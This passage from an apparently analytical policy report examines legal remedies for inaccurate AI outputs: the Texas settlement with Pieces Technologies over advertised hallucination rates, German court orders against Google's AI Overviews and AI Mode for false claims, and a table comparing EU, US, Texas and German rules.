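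It also matters whether the rate counts errors per summary or per claim. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries. If one summary in 100,000 contained a severe error, that would be 54 summaries. If the rate was per claim and each summary made 20 claims, there could be about 1,080 severe errors. Pieces also advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, or one per 100,000. A hospital would need to know how "critical" differed from "severe" and who classified the errors.

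McDermott Will & Emery's *Texas AG's Landmark AI Settlement* explains that whenever Pieces advertises a metric or benchmark for its AI's output, the settlement requires it to clearly disclose what the metric means and how it was calculated. *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* (Singer, Hutnik and colleagues, 2024) describes an alternative, which is to have an outside auditor substantiate the figure. Either would give a hospital something to check, but disclosure doesn't ensure that the figure is correct, whereas an auditor has to examine it.

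Pieces also agreed not to make unsubstantiated claims about its products' accuracy, testing or training data, and to disclose any financial arrangements with people who endorse them. It must give customers documentation of "known or reasonably knowable" risks, including injuries that inaccurate output could cause, and what they need to watch for patterns of inaccuracy. The phrase "reasonably knowable" resembles the negligence test, but it applies to the company's warnings and not to what the software writes about a patient.

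These duties last five years, with periodic state monitoring, according to Rangel's *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation* (2024). Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that the state could rescind the agreement on request after one year. Pieces paid no penalty, although Privacy World's *Texas attorney general settles with healthcare AI firm over false claims* (2024) notes that the law allows up to $10,000 per violation.

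The case shows that a state can use an existing law to act against a doubtful accuracy claim. A state could do the same if the maker of a medicines assistant advertised "99.9% accurate drug advice". However, this approach would not work against a company that advertised no figure, and strict enforcement could lead cautious companies to publish less. Article 15 would remove that option for high-risk systems, because their providers will have to declare the systems' accuracy.

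### German courts and false AI answers

German courts have ruled on individual falsehoods. In May 2026 a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), ordered Google to stop making a series of false or unfounded claims about two publishers in its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above search results. When someone searched for a publisher's name with the German word for "scam", a combination Google's own search box suggested, the overview answered yes and accused the publishers of subscription traps and frequent name changes.

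The overview had mixed the publishers up with other companies. Its first source was a law firm's article that did not mention them. The publishers complained to Google on 2 February, and similar text still appeared on 10 February.

Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information, so it should be liable only if it ignored a complaint about an obvious violation. That is roughly how German law treats ordinary search results. The court disagreed because the overview had its own wording and structure and contained claims found on none of the linked pages. It treated the overview as Google's own statement and held Google responsible regardless of fault. The links did not change this, since readers had no particular reason to doubt an answer that was complete in itself.

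The court also found that Google could have checked the overview against the pages it was based on. Software can already do much of this, as HalluHard's citation checks show. Citing a source that never mentions the company in question should be one of the easier errors to catch.

Several of the court's other decisions deal with problems that any adjudicator of AI statements would face:

- **Meaning.** The court asked what a reasonable and unprejudiced audience would understand. What the speaker intended did not matter, just as it would not under a truthfulness standard.
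- **Missing evidence.** Google had to show that reputation-damaging factual claims were true, and reviews by unknown customers were not enough. But the publishers had to disprove a harmless claim that they worked with a certain company, and they lost on that point because they offered no evidence.
- **Implied claims.** The publishers also wanted to ban a conclusion that readers might draw from the overview. The court refused, because the overview never stated it. Under German law, an implied claim must be factual and practically force itself on the reader before a court can ban it.
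- **Opinions.** The court gave less weight to Google's freedom of expression because an algorithm had generated the opinions, which also rested on false facts. Security Management reported that AI statements have no free speech protection, but the court accepted that Google could in principle rely on it.

The decision on implied claims suggests that similar reasoning would make it hard to ban the juice company's remark about vitamin C and breakfast. The publishers also had to prove that the overviews had appeared. They used emailed copies and a printout, but signed outputs would have made this much simpler.

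If Google repeats the banned claims, it faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, or detention of its managers. The text had already changed by the time of the judgment, but the court found that the algorithms might produce it again. Google said it would appeal and told reporters that the "overwhelming majority" of AI Overviews were accurate. Even if that is true, it would not help in a case like this one, because the court did not need to know how often the overviews were wrong.

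A second order, from Aachen in September 2026, comes closer to the idea of a negligent falsehood. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes how Google's AI Mode, a search feature that writes longer answers, attributed another professor's criminal conviction to a doctor. The doctor wrote to Google the day he learned of it, but Google declined to act. The court pointed out that if Google had entered the doctor's objections into its own AI, it would have identified the statements as false.

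The Aachen court in effect applied the negligence test to the system that made the error, not to AI systems in general. This test is easy to run after a complaint, but a weak system might repeat its error when challenged, and a system that agrees with every challenge would also label true statements false.

Both decisions came in proceedings for urgent temporary relief, and other German courts may decide differently. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) notes that a Berlin court ruled on AI search days after the Munich court, and describes the question as an emerging debate. The law firm SKW Schwarz compared the Munich ruling with another German decision and found that the courts took different approaches. In both cases, though, much depended on whether the AI's output counted as the provider's own statement.

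The law behind these rulings protects the person or company that a falsehood is about. The patient on imatinib could not rely on it, because "grapefruit juice is fine" damages nobody's reputation. The AI Act would not have helped the publishers either. The Munich court noted that the Act, to the extent that it applied yet, only let them complain to a regulator, in addition to any rights they had under other laws.

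### The rules compared

| Rule | What someone must measure or show | Who evaluates | Threshold | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 (from December 2027) | Accuracy, with the metric declared in the instructions | The provider, subject to regulators | "Appropriate" for the purpose and the state of the art | €15 million or 3% of global turnover |
| US truth-seeking rule | No required metric; agencies may request benchmark scores | The vendor supplies documents and the agency judges them | None in numbers | Termination if the vendor refuses to correct a violation |
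| Texas consumer law, as applied to Pieces | Any metric the company advertises, with its definition and method | The company or an outside auditor, with state monitoring | The advertised figure must not mislead | Up to $10,000 per violation; none imposed on Pieces |
| German law on damaging falsehoods | Whether a particular statement is false or unfounded | A court, after a complaint | One unlawful statement is enough | A court order, then up to €250,000 per repeat |
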